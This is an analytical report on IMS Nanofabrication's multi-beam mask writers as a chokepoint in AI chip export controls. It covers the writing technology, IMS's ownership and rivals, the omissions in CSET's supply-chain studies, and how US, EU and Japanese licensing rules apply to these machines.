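# IMS Nanofabrication and mask writers as a chokepoint in AI chip export controls

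## What mask writers do and what IMS makes

A mask writer is a machine that draws the pattern of one chip layer on a photomask, the plate a factory uses to print that layer on silicon wafers. Most mask writers draw with electrons, and some use a laser for coarser patterns. IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company based in a small town outside Vienna and controlled by Intel, sold the first commercial multi-beam mask writer, which uses a very large number of electron beams at once. Chipmakers now depend on multi-beam machines for their most advanced masks, including those for the processors that train and run large AI models. These machines have some importance for AI policy because the United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment partly to limit who can build such processors.

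### From design file to wafer

Chip designers supply a file of the shapes in each layer. An exact copy of those shapes on a mask would print badly, because light spreads as it leaves the mask, rounding corners and shortening narrow lines. Software therefore distorts the shapes in advance to compensate, a step called optical proximity correction. Inverse lithography, which requires more computation, starts from the wanted print and calculates backwards to the mask that would produce it. The resulting mask pattern usually has many curves.

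The mask shop starts with a blank, a six-inch square plate covered with a patternable film and then a layer of resist, a chemical coating that electrons alter. The mask writer exposes the resist along the pattern, a developer washes part of the resist away, and etching transfers the pattern into the film. After inspection and repair, the mask goes into a lithography scanner, which projects a reduced image of it onto a wafer that is also coated with resist. The factory processes that layer and then uses a different mask for the next one, so each design needs a set of masks.

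SemiAnalysis' *Austria’s Silent Monopolies On Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an undated article from a chip research and consulting firm, likens the mask to a stencil and the writer to the tool that draws the stencil. It puts the cost of a mask set at up to $50 million for a 3 nm class "node". (A node is a generation of manufacturing process. The number in its name no longer measures anything in particular on the chip.)

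The writer takes hours to write a single mask, while the scanner prints the mask's whole pattern in a fraction of a second and repeats it across wafer after wafer. Suppose a design needed 60 masks and each took five hours. One writer would finish the set in twelve and a half days, and the factory could then print from it for months. So a machine far too slow to pattern wafers directly can still serve a very fast factory, and the world needs few of them. SemiAnalysis points out that masks gather defects with use, and the mask shop has to repair or replace them during production.

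### Writing with one beam

The older type of electron-beam mask writer, the single-beam or variable-shaped-beam writer, exposes one shaped spot at a time. Software cuts the pattern into small rectangles and triangles. An electron source sends a beam through a square opening, and deflectors steer the beam over a second opening so that only the overlap gets through. Changing the overlap changes the size and shape of the spot. Lenses shrink the spot onto the resist for one brief flash, or "shot". The beam then switches off, the deflectors settle on the next position, and the cycle repeats.

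Writing time is roughly the number of shots times the time per shot:

*T* ≈ *N* × (*D*/*J* + *s*)

Here *N* is the number of shots, *D* the dose of electric charge that the resist needs per unit of area, *J* the beam's current density, and *s* the settling time between shots. Stage movement and calibration add more time. A trillion shots at a tenth of a microsecond each take about 28 hours.

More complex patterns increase *N* because they need more shots. A long straight line needs few. Optical proximity correction breaks that line into jogs and surrounds it with assist features, which are extra shapes too small to print, and all of these need their own shots. Curves need the most because the machine can only approximate them with a staircase of thin rectangles, and smoother curves need more rectangles. Below the 10 nm node, single-beam writers take more than a day per mask.

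### Writing with several hundred thousand beams

The IMS design also begins with a single electron source. Lenses spread the beam into a wide parallel stream, which passes through a plate with more than 260,000 tiny holes and emerges as that many separate beamlets. Directly behind the plate is a chip with a pair of electrodes for each beamlet. A voltage across the electrodes pushes the beamlet slightly aside, so that it hits a stopping plate further down. Without a voltage, the beamlet continues through lenses that shrink the whole array 200 times and project it onto the mask. The length of time each beamlet stays on sets the local dose, which can be varied in steps. The mask moves underneath during writing so that the array sweeps over the entire writing area.

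The sweep covers every part of that area whatever the pattern looks like. A curve takes no longer than a straight edge, because both are only instructions about which beamlets to switch and for how long. Writing time now depends on something like

*T* ≈ *A* × *D*/*I*

where *A* is the area, *D* the dose and *I* the combined current of the beamlets. The number of shots has dropped out. Complexity survives as a computing problem, since electronics must turn the pattern into switching instructions fast enough to keep the beamlets busy. The dose has not dropped out, and IMS cannot simply turn up the current to compensate, because electrons repel one another and a denser stream gives a blurrier image.

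IMS's first production model, the MBMW-101, had 262,000 beams. The release dates of its successors come from an IMS conference abstract, *MBMW-301* (2023), which also lists an improved version of the second generation, the MBMW-261, for 2022. IMS's published specifications for the main models it now offers are these:

| Model | Released | Beams | Target nodes | Writing time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
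| MBMW-201 | 2019 | more than 260,000 | 7, 5 and 3 nm production; 2 nm research | shorter than the MBMW-101's |
| MBMW-100 Flex | 2023 | built on the MBMW-201 platform | 32 to 10 nm | 3 to 5 hours |
| MBMW-301 | 2023 | about 590,000 | 2 nm and beyond | comparable to the MBMW-201's |

The MBMW-301 has twice the current density and three times the data rate of the MBMW-201, so it can use resists that need a higher dose without taking longer to write a mask. IMS designed it to make masks for High-NA EUV scanners, the newest and highest-resolution kind, and to resolve features below 20 nm on those masks.

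*Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026), an abstract by IMS staff, gives the latest comparison with single-beam machines. It reports that multi-beam writing is more than ten times faster for EUV masks at the 2 nm node. This is a vendor's figure for the masks that suit its product best. The two formulas suggest that the advantage shrinks as patterns get simpler, and a single-beam writer may well finish first on a sparse enough pattern.

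### Why EUV masks call for multi-beam writing

EUV lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm in the most advanced DUV tools, so it can print much finer detail. The mask has to contain that detail, which creates two problems for single-beam writers.

One is the resist. A sensitive resist needs few electrons and writes quickly, but electrons arrive at random, so with few of them the number landing on each small spot varies a lot. A dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre puts about 620 electrons on a square 10 nm across, with a typical variation of 4%. A tenth of that dose puts about 62 there, and the variation rises to 13%, which makes edges ragged and line widths uneven. Mask makers therefore choose less sensitive resists for fine work and accept the higher dose. On a single-beam writer, the higher dose lengthens every one of an enormous number of shots.

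The other burden is curved shapes, which single-beam writers handle worst but which inverse lithography uses to give better prints. *MBMW-301* (Kuhn, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports that IMS's second-generation machines do well at writing the most complex curved structures on advanced EUV masks at full speed, on resists of medium to low sensitivity. Curved patterns can improve DUV masks too, but EUV masks tend to combine both burdens.

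Single-beam machines can still write many DUV masks. They routinely write masks for nodes older than 32 nm and are still workable between 32 and 10 nm. IMS introduced the Flex to win over mask shops in that range, promoting its running costs as much as its capability. Below 10 nm, a single-beam writer can take more than a day to write a heavily corrected DUV mask, which is expensive but possible. Even the newest chips have less demanding layers that factories print with DUV light, using simpler masks.

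SemiAnalysis calls IMS's machines "required" for everything beyond 7 nm. This is probably right about commercial production but slightly too strong as a claim about physics, since a single-beam writer can still draw an EUV mask slowly. A manufacturer with no access to multi-beam tools could try to compensate by running more single-beam machines, but at the 2 nm node it would need more than ten to match the speed of one IMS machine. Matching the quality would be harder. Trojer and colleagues say the older machines have reached their limits in pattern fidelity as well as productivity, and when a plate spends days under the beam, temperature and electronics have a long time to drift.

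### The company, its owners and its rivals

IMS began in Vienna in 1985 and is now based in Brunn am Gebirge, just south of the city. It describes itself as an Austrian business whose customers are the world's largest chip manufacturers. Trojer and colleagues name five companies that gain from the faster writing: Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer.

Intel first invested in IMS in 2009 and bought the remaining stakes in 2015, according to I-Connect007's *Intel to Sell Minority Stake in IMS Nanofabrication Business to TSMC*. On 21 June 2023, Intel (2023) announced the sale of about 20% to the investment firm Bain Capital, valuing IMS at about $4.3 billion. On 12 September, Intel (2023) announced that TSMC would buy about 10% at the same valuation, and that IMS would remain a standalone subsidiary with Intel as majority owner.

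Those proportions have hardly changed. Intel's report for the quarter that ended on 27 June 2026 puts outside ownership of IMS at 32%, the same as a year earlier, which leaves Intel with 68% (Intel, 2026). No further sale was publicly known by early December 2026. IMS is much smaller than Intel. The outside owners' share of IMS's profit for the first half of 2026 was $10 million, which implies a total profit of about $31 million, while Intel had revenue of $16.1 billion in the second quarter alone.

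IMS's machines come from Austria, an EU member state, but its controlling owner, Intel, is American. The US government also has a stake in Intel. Under an August 2025 agreement with the Department of Commerce, Intel released 13 million of its shares to the government in the first half of 2026, with another 143 million held in escrow. TSMC is both a customer and a shareholder of IMS.

IMS's main competitor is NuFlare, a Japanese company in the Toshiba group. NuFlare makes single-beam mask writers and brought out a multi-beam machine in 2022, six years after IMS. IMS says NuFlare's multi-beam machine follows the same basic concept as its own and has the same number of beams, final beam energy and array size. But NuFlare's machine accelerates the electrons to full energy before they reach the switching chip. This produces X-rays that damage the chip's electronics. IMS's machine sends the electrons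 through the chip at a tenth of that energy and accelerates them afterwards. IMS says its switching assembly lasts more than two and a half years on average, compared with about one year reported for NuFlare's design.

IMS is not a neutral judge of a competitor's machine, but its claim is specific and the physics behind it is sound. SemiAnalysis also rated NuFlare's tools slower and less precise, and said IMS had made over 95% of the multi-beam writers in production use. NuFlare was only starting to enter the market at the time, so this assessment may now overstate IMS's lead.

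JEOL, also Japanese, both competes with IMS in electron-beam mask writers and supplies it. IMS Nanofabrication's *IMS and JEOL partner to provide world’s 1st production Multi-Beam Mask Writer* (2017) announces a long-term agreement under which JEOL provides the platform and the air-bearing stage that moves the mask in vacuum. The MBMW-301 still uses a JEOL stage. An IMS machine is therefore partly Japanese, and the known alternatives to it are also Japanese.

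This concentration is why people call mask writers a chokepoint. A chokepoint is an item that is needed to make advanced chips and that only a few suppliers, all in cooperating countries, can provide. If those countries agree to withhold it, a buyer elsewhere must go without, build a substitute or make do with something worse.

To cripple the chip supply chain, Austria would need at least the acquiescence of Japan, which supplies the stage and is home to NuFlare, although SemiAnalysis jokes that Austria could do it "singlehandedly". The effect would also be slow, because a factory can keep printing from its finished masks, and a mask shop that already owns a writer can keep making more until the writer's parts wear out. A refusal to sell new machines would first affect companies that have none.

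## What CSET's supply chain studies say, and where IMS is missing

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published two papers in January 2021 on the American and allied lead in chipmaking. One surveys the supply chain and the other recommends export controls. Both papers treat the machines that make photomasks as a serious weakness for China. But the survey doesn't list IMS among the leading makers, and the other paper omits Austria from the governments whose cooperation on these machines would be essential.

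### The 2021 survey

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, broke chip production into its parts and looked at who supplies each one. Most of their data are from 2019. They credited a company's sales to the country of its headquarters, wherever its factories are, and acknowledged that this can misrepresent a country's strength. They used their own judgement to rate American and Chinese capabilities in each part as high, moderate, low, or minimal to none.

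Khan and colleagues defined a chokepoint in the usual way, as a necessary item that only the United States and its allies produce, but they applied the label wherever they rated China low or worse. This is looser, because a low rating can mean that China makes a simple version. For example, two Chinese companies made basic ion implanters, which embed atoms in silicon to change how it conducts electricity, but they still called these tools a "moderate" chokepoint.

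The case for mask-making tools was clearer. The survey names Japan, Germany, the United States and Sweden as the only producers of electron-beam and laser lithography tools, and calls the tools a "critical chokepoint" for China's photomask production. Only EUV scanners and immersion DUV scanners, the most advanced DUV type, rank higher, as China's "top chokepoint".

Buyers spent $0.49 billion on electron-beam mask-making tools in 2019, compared with $3.1 billion on EUV scanners and $5.8 billion on immersion scanners. They spent another $20 million on electron-beam tools that write directly onto wafers, so mask making accounted for about 96% of the electron-beam market. Spending on laser tools was $85 million.

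The survey lists four leading firms in electron-beam mask making: NuFlare and JEOL of Japan, Applied Materials of the United States and Vistec of Germany. It omits IMS, which had been selling multi-beam writers since 2016. The survey also puts single-beam and multi-beam machines in the same row, so a reader cannot see that the most advanced masks depend on multi-beam machines.

Austria appears elsewhere in the survey because of another company, EV Group. It makes wafer bonders, which join silicon wafers together; nanoimprint tools, which stamp patterns instead of projecting them; and mask aligners. Mask aligners print from finished masks and do not draw them, and Khan and colleagues thought they lacked strategic importance.

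CSET soon gave the US government this picture of Austria. In April 2021, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on chipmaking tools, was collecting comments on supply chain risks. CSET sent it a table of 13 technologies that a single foreign country dominates, with market shares from the survey (CSET 2021). The table lists Austria for wafer bonders, with 83% of the market, but omits mask writers. CSET presented the table as a sample, so the omission proves little by itself, but an official who relied on it would have associated Austria with wafer bonders instead of mask writers.

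### Why Khan paired masks with mask writers

The companion paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), proposes several options for export controls based on the survey's findings. One is to control advanced photomasks and resists together with the electron-beam and laser tools that make masks.

Controlling only masks or only mask writers would leave an easy way around the control. If the allies withheld only masks, China could import mask writers and make its own. If they withheld only mask writers, Chinese factories could keep buying finished masks abroad. If they withheld both, China would have to develop the machines before it could make the masks. Khan thought masks would be simple to regulate, since each one belongs to a single chip design and each design to a single node. Mask writers are harder to sort by node, because a machine that can write 3 nm masks can also write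 28 nm ones.

Khan expected controls on masks and mask writers to take effect slowly. They could freeze or shrink China's advanced production, but imported equipment might last for years before it fell into disrepair. Controls on resists would take effect faster because factories use up resists.

He also wrote that a robust chokepoint should be tangible, hard to copy and expensive. It should depend on know-how that nobody has fully written down and come from few suppliers, preferably because high costs keep others out. IMS's machines seem to fit this description well. The company took 31 years from its founding to produce its first commercial multi-beam writer, and even NuFlare, an established rival, was slow to follow.

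For each chokepoint, Khan gave a "minimum viable group" of governments that would have to cooperate, though he preferred that every chip-producing nation join. For electron-beam mask-making tools, the group is Japan, the United States and Germany, the home countries of the four firms in the survey. Austria is not in this group, though Khan included it in the groups for nanoimprint tools and wafer manufacturing equipment.

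Austria is missing again from Khan's proposed forum for aligning chip controls. He thought the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include Russia, might be too slow to reach consensus, so he proposed a smaller body and named the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom as its most important members. This list is too short even by his own tables, because two of his minimum groups need Austria, and a third would if IMS were added.

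### Comparing the market shares

A SemiAnalysis article gives a very different account of who supplies mask makers. It says that IMS made over 95% of the multi-beam writers then in production use and that IMS machines had made over 98% of production EUV masks, but it gives no source for either figure. The article seems to date from 2022, since it describes NuFlare's multi-beam machine as new and Micron's use of EUV as a future plan.

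According to SemiAnalysis, losing IMS's machines would disrupt the most advanced memory as well as the most advanced logic chips. Samsung and SK hynix were already using EUV for some of their newest DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and Micron was planning to follow. Together these three companies made more than 90% of the world's DRAM.

Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports instead that two Japanese companies, JEOL and NuFlare, produce 91% of electron-beam tools. This figure is based on the original data from the Supply Chain Explorer, an online guide to the chip industry run by CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO).

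Lin treated these machines as slow chip printers, unsuitable for mass production but cost-effective for prototypes and other chips needed in small numbers. The post does not mention that they make photomasks. According to the survey, direct chip production was only about 4% of the electron-beam market. Lin listed advanced photomasks as a separate chokepoint, with Japan supplying 53%, the United States 40% and Taiwan 7%, but did not connect them to the machines that write them.

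The 91% figure doesn't independently support the survey either. Our World in Data's *Assembly, testing and packaging* (2023), which reuses the Explorer's 2022 dataset, describes most of that dataset as taken from the CSET survey. Lin dated the data to around 2021, but the survey's market figures are mostly from 2019.

The three percentages measure different things:

| Share | Source | What it measures | Approximate date |
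|---|---|---|---|
| 91% for JEOL and NuFlare | Lin | market for all electron-beam lithography tools | 2019 |
| over 95% for IMS | SemiAnalysis | multi-beam mask writers in production use | 2022 |
| over 98% for IMS | SemiAnalysis | EUV masks made for production | 2022 |

All three can in principle be true, because a company can make nearly all the machines of one type and still have a small share of a market that includes the older type. EUV production was also still new in 2019. Khan notes that TSMC had introduced its 7 nm node with DUV tools and used EUV only in a later version. Demand for EUV masks, and so for IMS's machines, must have been much lower in 2019 than in 2022.

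The survey's market figures weaken this explanation. The whole electron-beam market in the survey is worth about $510 million. If JEOL and NuFlare had 91% of it, all other companies, including Applied Materials and Vistec, shared about $46 million. That seems too little to include IMS, which had been selling machines for three years and which investors would value at $4.3 billion in 2023. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, but it seems more likely that the dataset omitted IMS's sales or counted them under another name.

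Leaving IMS out would have inflated the Japanese share considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that IMS sold $200 million worth of machines in 2019 and the data included none of those sales. The whole market would have been $710 million, and JEOL and NuFlare's combined share would have been 65%.

The 91% figure for JEOL and NuFlare is almost certainly out of date. The sales page for MarketPublishers' *Global Electron Beam Lithography Equipment and Mask Writers Market 2025*, a weak source, puts multi-beam equipment at about 72% of electron-beam revenue. If this is roughly right, JEOL and NuFlare could reach 91% only by taking seven-eighths of multi-beam sales and all other electron-beam sales. That would contradict both SemiAnalysis and IMS, which describes itself as the market leader in multi-beam writers.

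CSET's papers do not explain why IMS is missing. The data may have credited its machines to its partner JEOL, in which case the 91% may already include some of IMS's sales. Another possibility is that the survey overlooked IMS because Intel owned all of it in 2019. The survey drew on market data from the firm VLSI Research, and a survey of equipment companies could easily miss a chipmaker's subsidiary. IMS may also have fallen below the cut, since the survey lists only "top firms", though it would be odd for IMS to miss a list that includes Vistec.

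### The revised survey and the 2025 update

CSET has revised *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* since its first release. The notice that replaced the original file directs readers to the new version but doesn't list the changes. In the data Lin used, all companies other than JEOL and NuFlare together still had only 9% of the electron-beam market.

The Explorer itself changed more in July 2025, when ETO's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* announced market shares for individual companies and a move from 2019 to 2024 data where available. CSET published an analysis of the new figures alongside it. The analysis is based on revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights, which supplements their answers with public information and modelling.

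The analysis shows China gaining ground in several kinds of equipment between 2019 and 2024. Its share of deposition tools, which coat wafers with thin films, rose from 2% to 7%, and its share of tools for etching and cleaning wafers rose from under 3% to almost 9%. China also gained eight percentage points in machines that polish wafers flat, mostly through one company, Hwatsing Technology. It gained almost nothing in lithography. The Netherlands held 79% of that market in 2024 and Japan 17%, while China's share was only 4% even in i-line tools, an old type that factories use for less advanced chips.

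The lithography figure is not evidence about mask writers, because electron-beam mask-making tools made up only about 4% of spending on lithography machines in the 2019 survey. If China had captured a tenth of that niche, its share of the whole lithography market would have risen by less than half a percentage point. CSET also warns that market share lags behind innovation and should not be used to judge what a company can build.

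Neither CSET's 2025 analysis nor ETO's announcement mentions mask writers, IMS or Austria, though the company data in ETO's *Supply Chain Explorer* may still include IMS. If it does, IMS's sales would be listed under the United States rather than Austria. The Explorer's documentation defines a company's nationality as that of its ultimate parent, and Intel owns 68% of IMS.

ETO acknowledges that this convention makes the tool less useful for questions about where production happens. Export licensing depends partly on that location, because the government of the country a machine ships from normally has to approve the shipment.

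### What leaving Austria out would cost

Adding IMS would, if anything, strengthen the finding that mask-making tools are a chokepoint, because the supply of the most advanced machines would turn out to be more concentrated than the survey suggests. It would also change which governments have to agree to export controls.

Khan's own rule was that all producing countries should apply a control together or not at all. His example was American satellite controls, which led companies in other countries to start building satellites for the customers that US firms could no longer serve. A buyer of mask writers would not have to wait for a new supplier. If Japan, the United States and Germany all refused to sell to a Chinese mask shop, the shop could still apply to buy from IMS, and the Austrian government, which would have had no part in the agreement, would decide on the licence. Because IMS now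 sells the Flex, this would undermine the control on older nodes too.

Mask writers were already on control lists, and Khan marked China's access to them as controlled in 2021, but this would not help much because a listing only obliges the exporter to apply for a licence. Khan observed that American officials typically approved licences for chipmaking equipment case by case, and he wanted governments to refuse them by default when the buyer was a Chinese chip factory. Austria and Japan could list the same machine and still make different licensing decisions.

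Leaving Austria out probably matters less in practice than this suggests, because two of the three governments in Khan's group have some influence over IMS. The United States can put pressure on Intel, and Japan is home to the company that supplies the stage. Either might be able to stop a sale that Austria was willing to allow. But influence over an owner or a supplier is slower and less certain than a licence decision, and using it against a partner that had never been consulted could damage diplomatic relations. Germany, the third government, is in the group because of Vistec, and refusing to license Vistec's machines would not stop a shipment from Brunn am Gebirge.

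## How export control lists cover mask writers

Austria, Japan and the United States all require a licence to export an advanced mask writer to China, but none of their control lists obliges them to refuse the licence. The US rules, as written, are more lenient towards mask writers than towards some of the masks these machines produce.

### From an agreed list to a licence decision

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, but the lists have no legal force until members write them into their own law. The EU copies them into an annex to its dual-use regulation, which binds Austria, where IMS is based, directly. The United States copies them into its Commerce Control List, and Japan into rules under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The EU and US lists share a numbering system, in which chipmaking equipment falls under 3B001.

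An exporter works out which entry describes its machine and applies to its national authority for a licence. For IMS, this is Austria's Federal Ministry of Economy, Energy and Tourism, because the European Commission doesn't issue licences. Wassenaar plays no part in decisions on individual sales. The ministry weighs Austria's international commitments, its foreign and security policy, the buyer's intended use and the risk of diversion. It must also check whether another EU country has recently refused an essentially identical sale, but it can still approve the sale if one has.

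### What the mask-making entry covers

The US wording comes from the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text, here as of August 2026. Paragraph f.3 of 3B001 covers equipment "specially designed" for mask making that has a deflected, focused beam of electrons, ions or laser light. The machine must also meet at least one of two precision tests:

- a spot size smaller than 65 nm together with an image placement error below 17 nm
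- a second-layer overlay error below 23 nm

Spot size here means the width of the beam at half its peak intensity. Image placement error is the distance between where a feature lands on the mask and where it should be. Overlay error is the misalignment between two patterns written one after the other on the same mask. Both errors are calculated as the average plus three standard deviations, so nearly all individual errors must be smaller than the stated figure.

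IMS's newest model, the MBMW-301, almost certainly passes both tests. IMS designed it to resolve features below 20 nm on the mask, and a 65 nm spot could not do this in a dense pattern. A spot with a bell-shaped profile multiplies the contrast of a regular line pattern by

exp(−2π²σ²/*p*²)

where *p* is the distance from one line to the next and σ is the spot's standard deviation, about 28 nm for a 65 nm spot. For 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps, *p* is 40 nm and the factor is below 0.0001. The lines would blur into a uniform exposure, so the machine's real spot must be much smaller.

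The two error limits are also easy for such a machine to meet. A standard scanner shrinks the mask pattern by a factor of four, so errors of 17 nm and 23 nm on the mask become about 4 nm and nearly 6 nm on the wafer. The same control list counts an immersion scanner as advanced only if its own overlay error is 1.5 nm or less. A mask that added 4 nm of error on the wafer would waste that precision, and IMS sells the MBMW-301 for the 2 nm node and beyond.

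The wording is slightly awkward for a multi-beam tool because it refers to "a" beam that is deflected. An IMS machine deflects beamlets to switch them off, so a lawyer might argue that the entry does not cover the beams that do the writing. This argument is weak because the entry requires only that the machine have a deflected, focused beam, and does not limit the number of beams. If the argument succeeded, the machine would probably fall under 3B991, a lower category that includes electron-beam mask-making systems with "electrostatic beam deflection". The United States controls that category only for anti-terrorism reasons, and those controls do not normally apply to China.

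The thresholds do not separate the newest machines from older ones. The Flex, IMS's model for older nodes, almost certainly meets them too, since it shares the MBMW-201's platform. A government that wanted to allow one model and refuse the other would have to do so through its licence decisions. The entry also covers specially designed components, so replacement parts for a machine already in China can need a licence.

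### Licensing policy towards China

US rules give each entry a reason for control, which determines where a licence is necessary and how officials review the application. Mask writers fall under national security, the reason that generally applies to goods on the Wassenaar list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*. The treatment of mask writers differs from that of scanners and EUV masks:

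| Item | Exports that need a US licence | Starting point for China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners and the most precise immersion scanners | to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | policy of the end-use rule on advanced chipmaking where that applies; otherwise usually case by case |
| Mask writers | to all countries outside a group of close partners | approval for civil users and uses; denial for a material contribution to weapons |
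| EUV masks | to all countries, with an exception for those with equivalent controls | denial |

An application to send a single American EUV mask to a civilian mask shop in China would face a presumption of denial, while an application to send the same shop an American machine that could write hundreds of them would fall under a general policy of approval. The machine would probably be more useful, because China cannot buy EUV scanners and its factories instead need heavily corrected DUV masks, which a fast mask writer can make.

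Officials can still refuse a sale. They must consider whether the Chinese government encourages the diversion of civilian imports to military use, and when several policies cover a sale, the strictest one applies. One of those policies is the end-use rule on equipment for factories that make advanced chips. It is less clear whether this rule covers mask shops, because the bureau treats each building as a separate facility unless chip production runs across connected buildings. Many mask shops are separate from the factories they supply, and some belong to other companies.

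EU law contains no presumption for or against sales to China, so the Austrian ministry decides each case on its merits. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry also decides case by case on exports by NuFlare and JEOL. All these countries usually keep licence decisions on named customers confidential, so a refusal might never become public.

The evidence on sales to China is indirect. CSET's 2021 survey listed no Chinese producers of electron-beam or laser lithography tools, so any such machines in Chinese mask shops at that time must have come from foreign companies. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that Chinese "entities of concern" had continued to buy chipmaking equipment made outside the United States with US technology. Its finding was about equipment in general, so it doesn't establish that IMS, NuFlare or JEOL had sold them mask writers.

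### Controls outside Wassenaar

Wassenaar's consensus rule gives every member, including Russia, a veto. Agreement on new semiconductor controls has largely stalled since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Mask writers were on the list long before that, and any member can block their removal or a stricter entry.

The supplier countries have instead added controls through their own laws, in something like the smaller forum that Khan proposed. The United States was first, adding controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its national list on 23 July 2023. It did not need to add mask writers, because it already controlled them.

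The American equipment rule of October 2023 added more types of tool to 3B001. Companies had objected to the 2022 controls because the United States was acting alone, which could let foreign suppliers take their business. One wanted the United States to get Wassenaar's approval first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait and that it was acting "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption".

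Under this rule and its successors, the stricter US controls on equipment for China now cover machines that coat EUV mask blanks, machines that make pellicles (the thin films that protect finished masks) and tools that inspect blanks and masks, but not mask writers. The omission is strange because scanners, like mask writers, were on the Wassenaar list, and officials still moved them to the stricter group. Officials may have thought the Wassenaar entry was enough for mask writers.

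In September 2024, the United States added EUV masks to its export control list, along with quantum computers and other items. The rule made masks harder to obtain but did not change the controls on the machines that write them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) describes the new controls as the result of long discussions with partners, several of which had already adopted similar ones. Countries with equivalent controls can receive the items without individual licences. *Qualms About Quantum*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, described the first eligible countries as close Western European allies plus Australia and Japan.

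The EU followed in 2025, adding semiconductor and quantum items to its own list that Wassenaar members had not agreed to control. These included EUV masks, so Austria must now require licenses for their export too. Over these two years, the allies did what Khan recommended for masks but left mask writers under their existing, looser entries.

### Whether US law reaches a machine built in Austria

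An Austrian licence may not be enough if US law also applies to the machine. US law could apply in several ways, most of which depend on the buyer or on where the machine ships from.

A foreign-made product falls under US controls if American parts that would need a licence for the destination make up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few countries such as Iran. If an IMS machine sold for $40 million, it would need to contain more than $10 million of such parts to be covered when exported to China. This seems unlikely for a machine with Austrian electron optics and a Japanese stage, but IMS would have to do the calculation for each model.

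The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. It consists of several rules, each with its own list of products and buyers. Hamamoto (2026) counts 11 of them in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide from a Japanese compliance software company.

The oldest foreign direct product rule, on national security, applies to a machine on the Wassenaar list if it is the direct product of certain controlled American technology and is going to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the rule also covers products of a plant, or of major plant equipment, that itself came from such technology. The rule may not apply to IMS's machines because IMS developed them in Austria, but technology from Intel could change that. Even if the rule did apply, the usual policy of approving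 exports to civil users would follow.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two rules. One covers equipment bound for China generally, but its product list omits mask writers. The other includes mask writers and applies to sales involving 16 companies that the United States has marked with "Footnote 5" on its Entity List, a register of restricted foreign organisations, because of their links to advanced chip production.

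IMS's machines almost certainly meet the Footnote 5 product test. The bureau presumes that any tool containing an integrated circuit meets it, since nearly all chip factories use some American equipment, and the part of an IMS machine that switches the beamlets is itself a chip. The 25% threshold doesn't exempt the machines either, because the bureau abolished it for listed equipment that contains an American chip and is going to one of these companies.

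Yet IMS would not need a US licence under this rule if it shipped the machine from Austria. According to the preamble in the Federal Register (2024), the licence requirement for this class of equipment applies only to shipments from countries outside a group called A:5, and to transfers within the buyer's country. Austria and Japan are in A:5, so the United States cannot use the rule to block direct sales by IMS, NuFlare or JEOL from their home countries.

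Intel's ownership matters when IMS ships from outside A:5, because the rule then exempts this equipment only if the exporter and its ultimate parent both have their headquarters in one of 33 listed countries. Austria is on that list, but the United States is not. If IMS shipped a machine from Taiwan to a Footnote 5 company, it would need a US licence because its parent is American, whereas an independent Austrian company would not.

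The rules for two other groups on the Entity List are harder to avoid. Footnote 1 mainly covers Huawei and related companies, and Footnote 4 covers organisations linked to advanced computing and supercomputers. Hamamoto found no exemption in either for shipments from Japan, and neither rule depends on whether the product is on a control list. Both also cover foreign-made parts for equipment that one of these organisations orders. If Huawei ordered a mask writer, a factory that used American tools to make the switching chip could need a US licence before supplying it to IMS. The United States could then block the sale by denying the licence, even if its rules did not cover the finished machine.

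These rules currently depend on which companies are listed, so they may not cover an unlisted mask shop that a listed chipmaker owns. In September 2025, the bureau extended the Footnote 1, 4 and 5 rules to foreign companies at least 50% owned by parties those rules cover, but it later suspended this change until 9 November 2026. The US and Chinese governments have since announced that the suspension will last until 10 January 2027.

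The United States also restricts what "US persons", who include US citizens and companies, may do to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods are entirely foreign. The October 2023 rule eased this restriction so that Americans could keep working for companies based in allied countries, which should protect most American staff at IMS. Intel is a US person and would have to be careful about helping with a sale to China. IMS is organised under Austrian law, and Intel's ownership alone does not make it a US person.

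Intel's 68% stake in IMS gives it a say in whom the company sells to, but US ownership alone does not bring an Austrian machine under US export controls. If a sale from Brunn am Gebirge to a civilian Chinese mask shop has no US link through parts, technology, people or a restricted buyer, it needs an Austrian export licence but not a US one.

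## Proposals to govern AI computing power through equipment supply

Most proposals to govern AI through chipmaking equipment focus on the scanners that print chips. One of them is a bill that the US Congress was preparing to attach to its annual defence bill in December 2026. The bill never mentions mask writers, but its original version would also put IMS's machines under a near-ban on sales to China. Such a ban would slow new chip designs much more than the production of existing ones, because one set of masks can print a very large number of chips.

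### Khan's plan to withhold tools and sell chips

The equipment controls that Khan proposed in 2021, which explicitly covered mask-making tools, were the first step of a two-step plan. If the United States and its allies denied China the tools, materials and software for advanced chip factories, Chinese buyers would have to keep importing advanced chips. The exporting countries could then monitor those imports and block the dangerous ones.

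Khan wanted to restrict the use of chips for military AI, nuclear weapons design, cryptography and AI-enabled surveillance, while allowing ordinary commercial sales to continue. He also wanted controls on buyers such as the Chinese military, supercomputing organisations and private companies with close ties to the state. Large purchases of cloud computing would need controls too, since a customer can rent a chip abroad without importing it.

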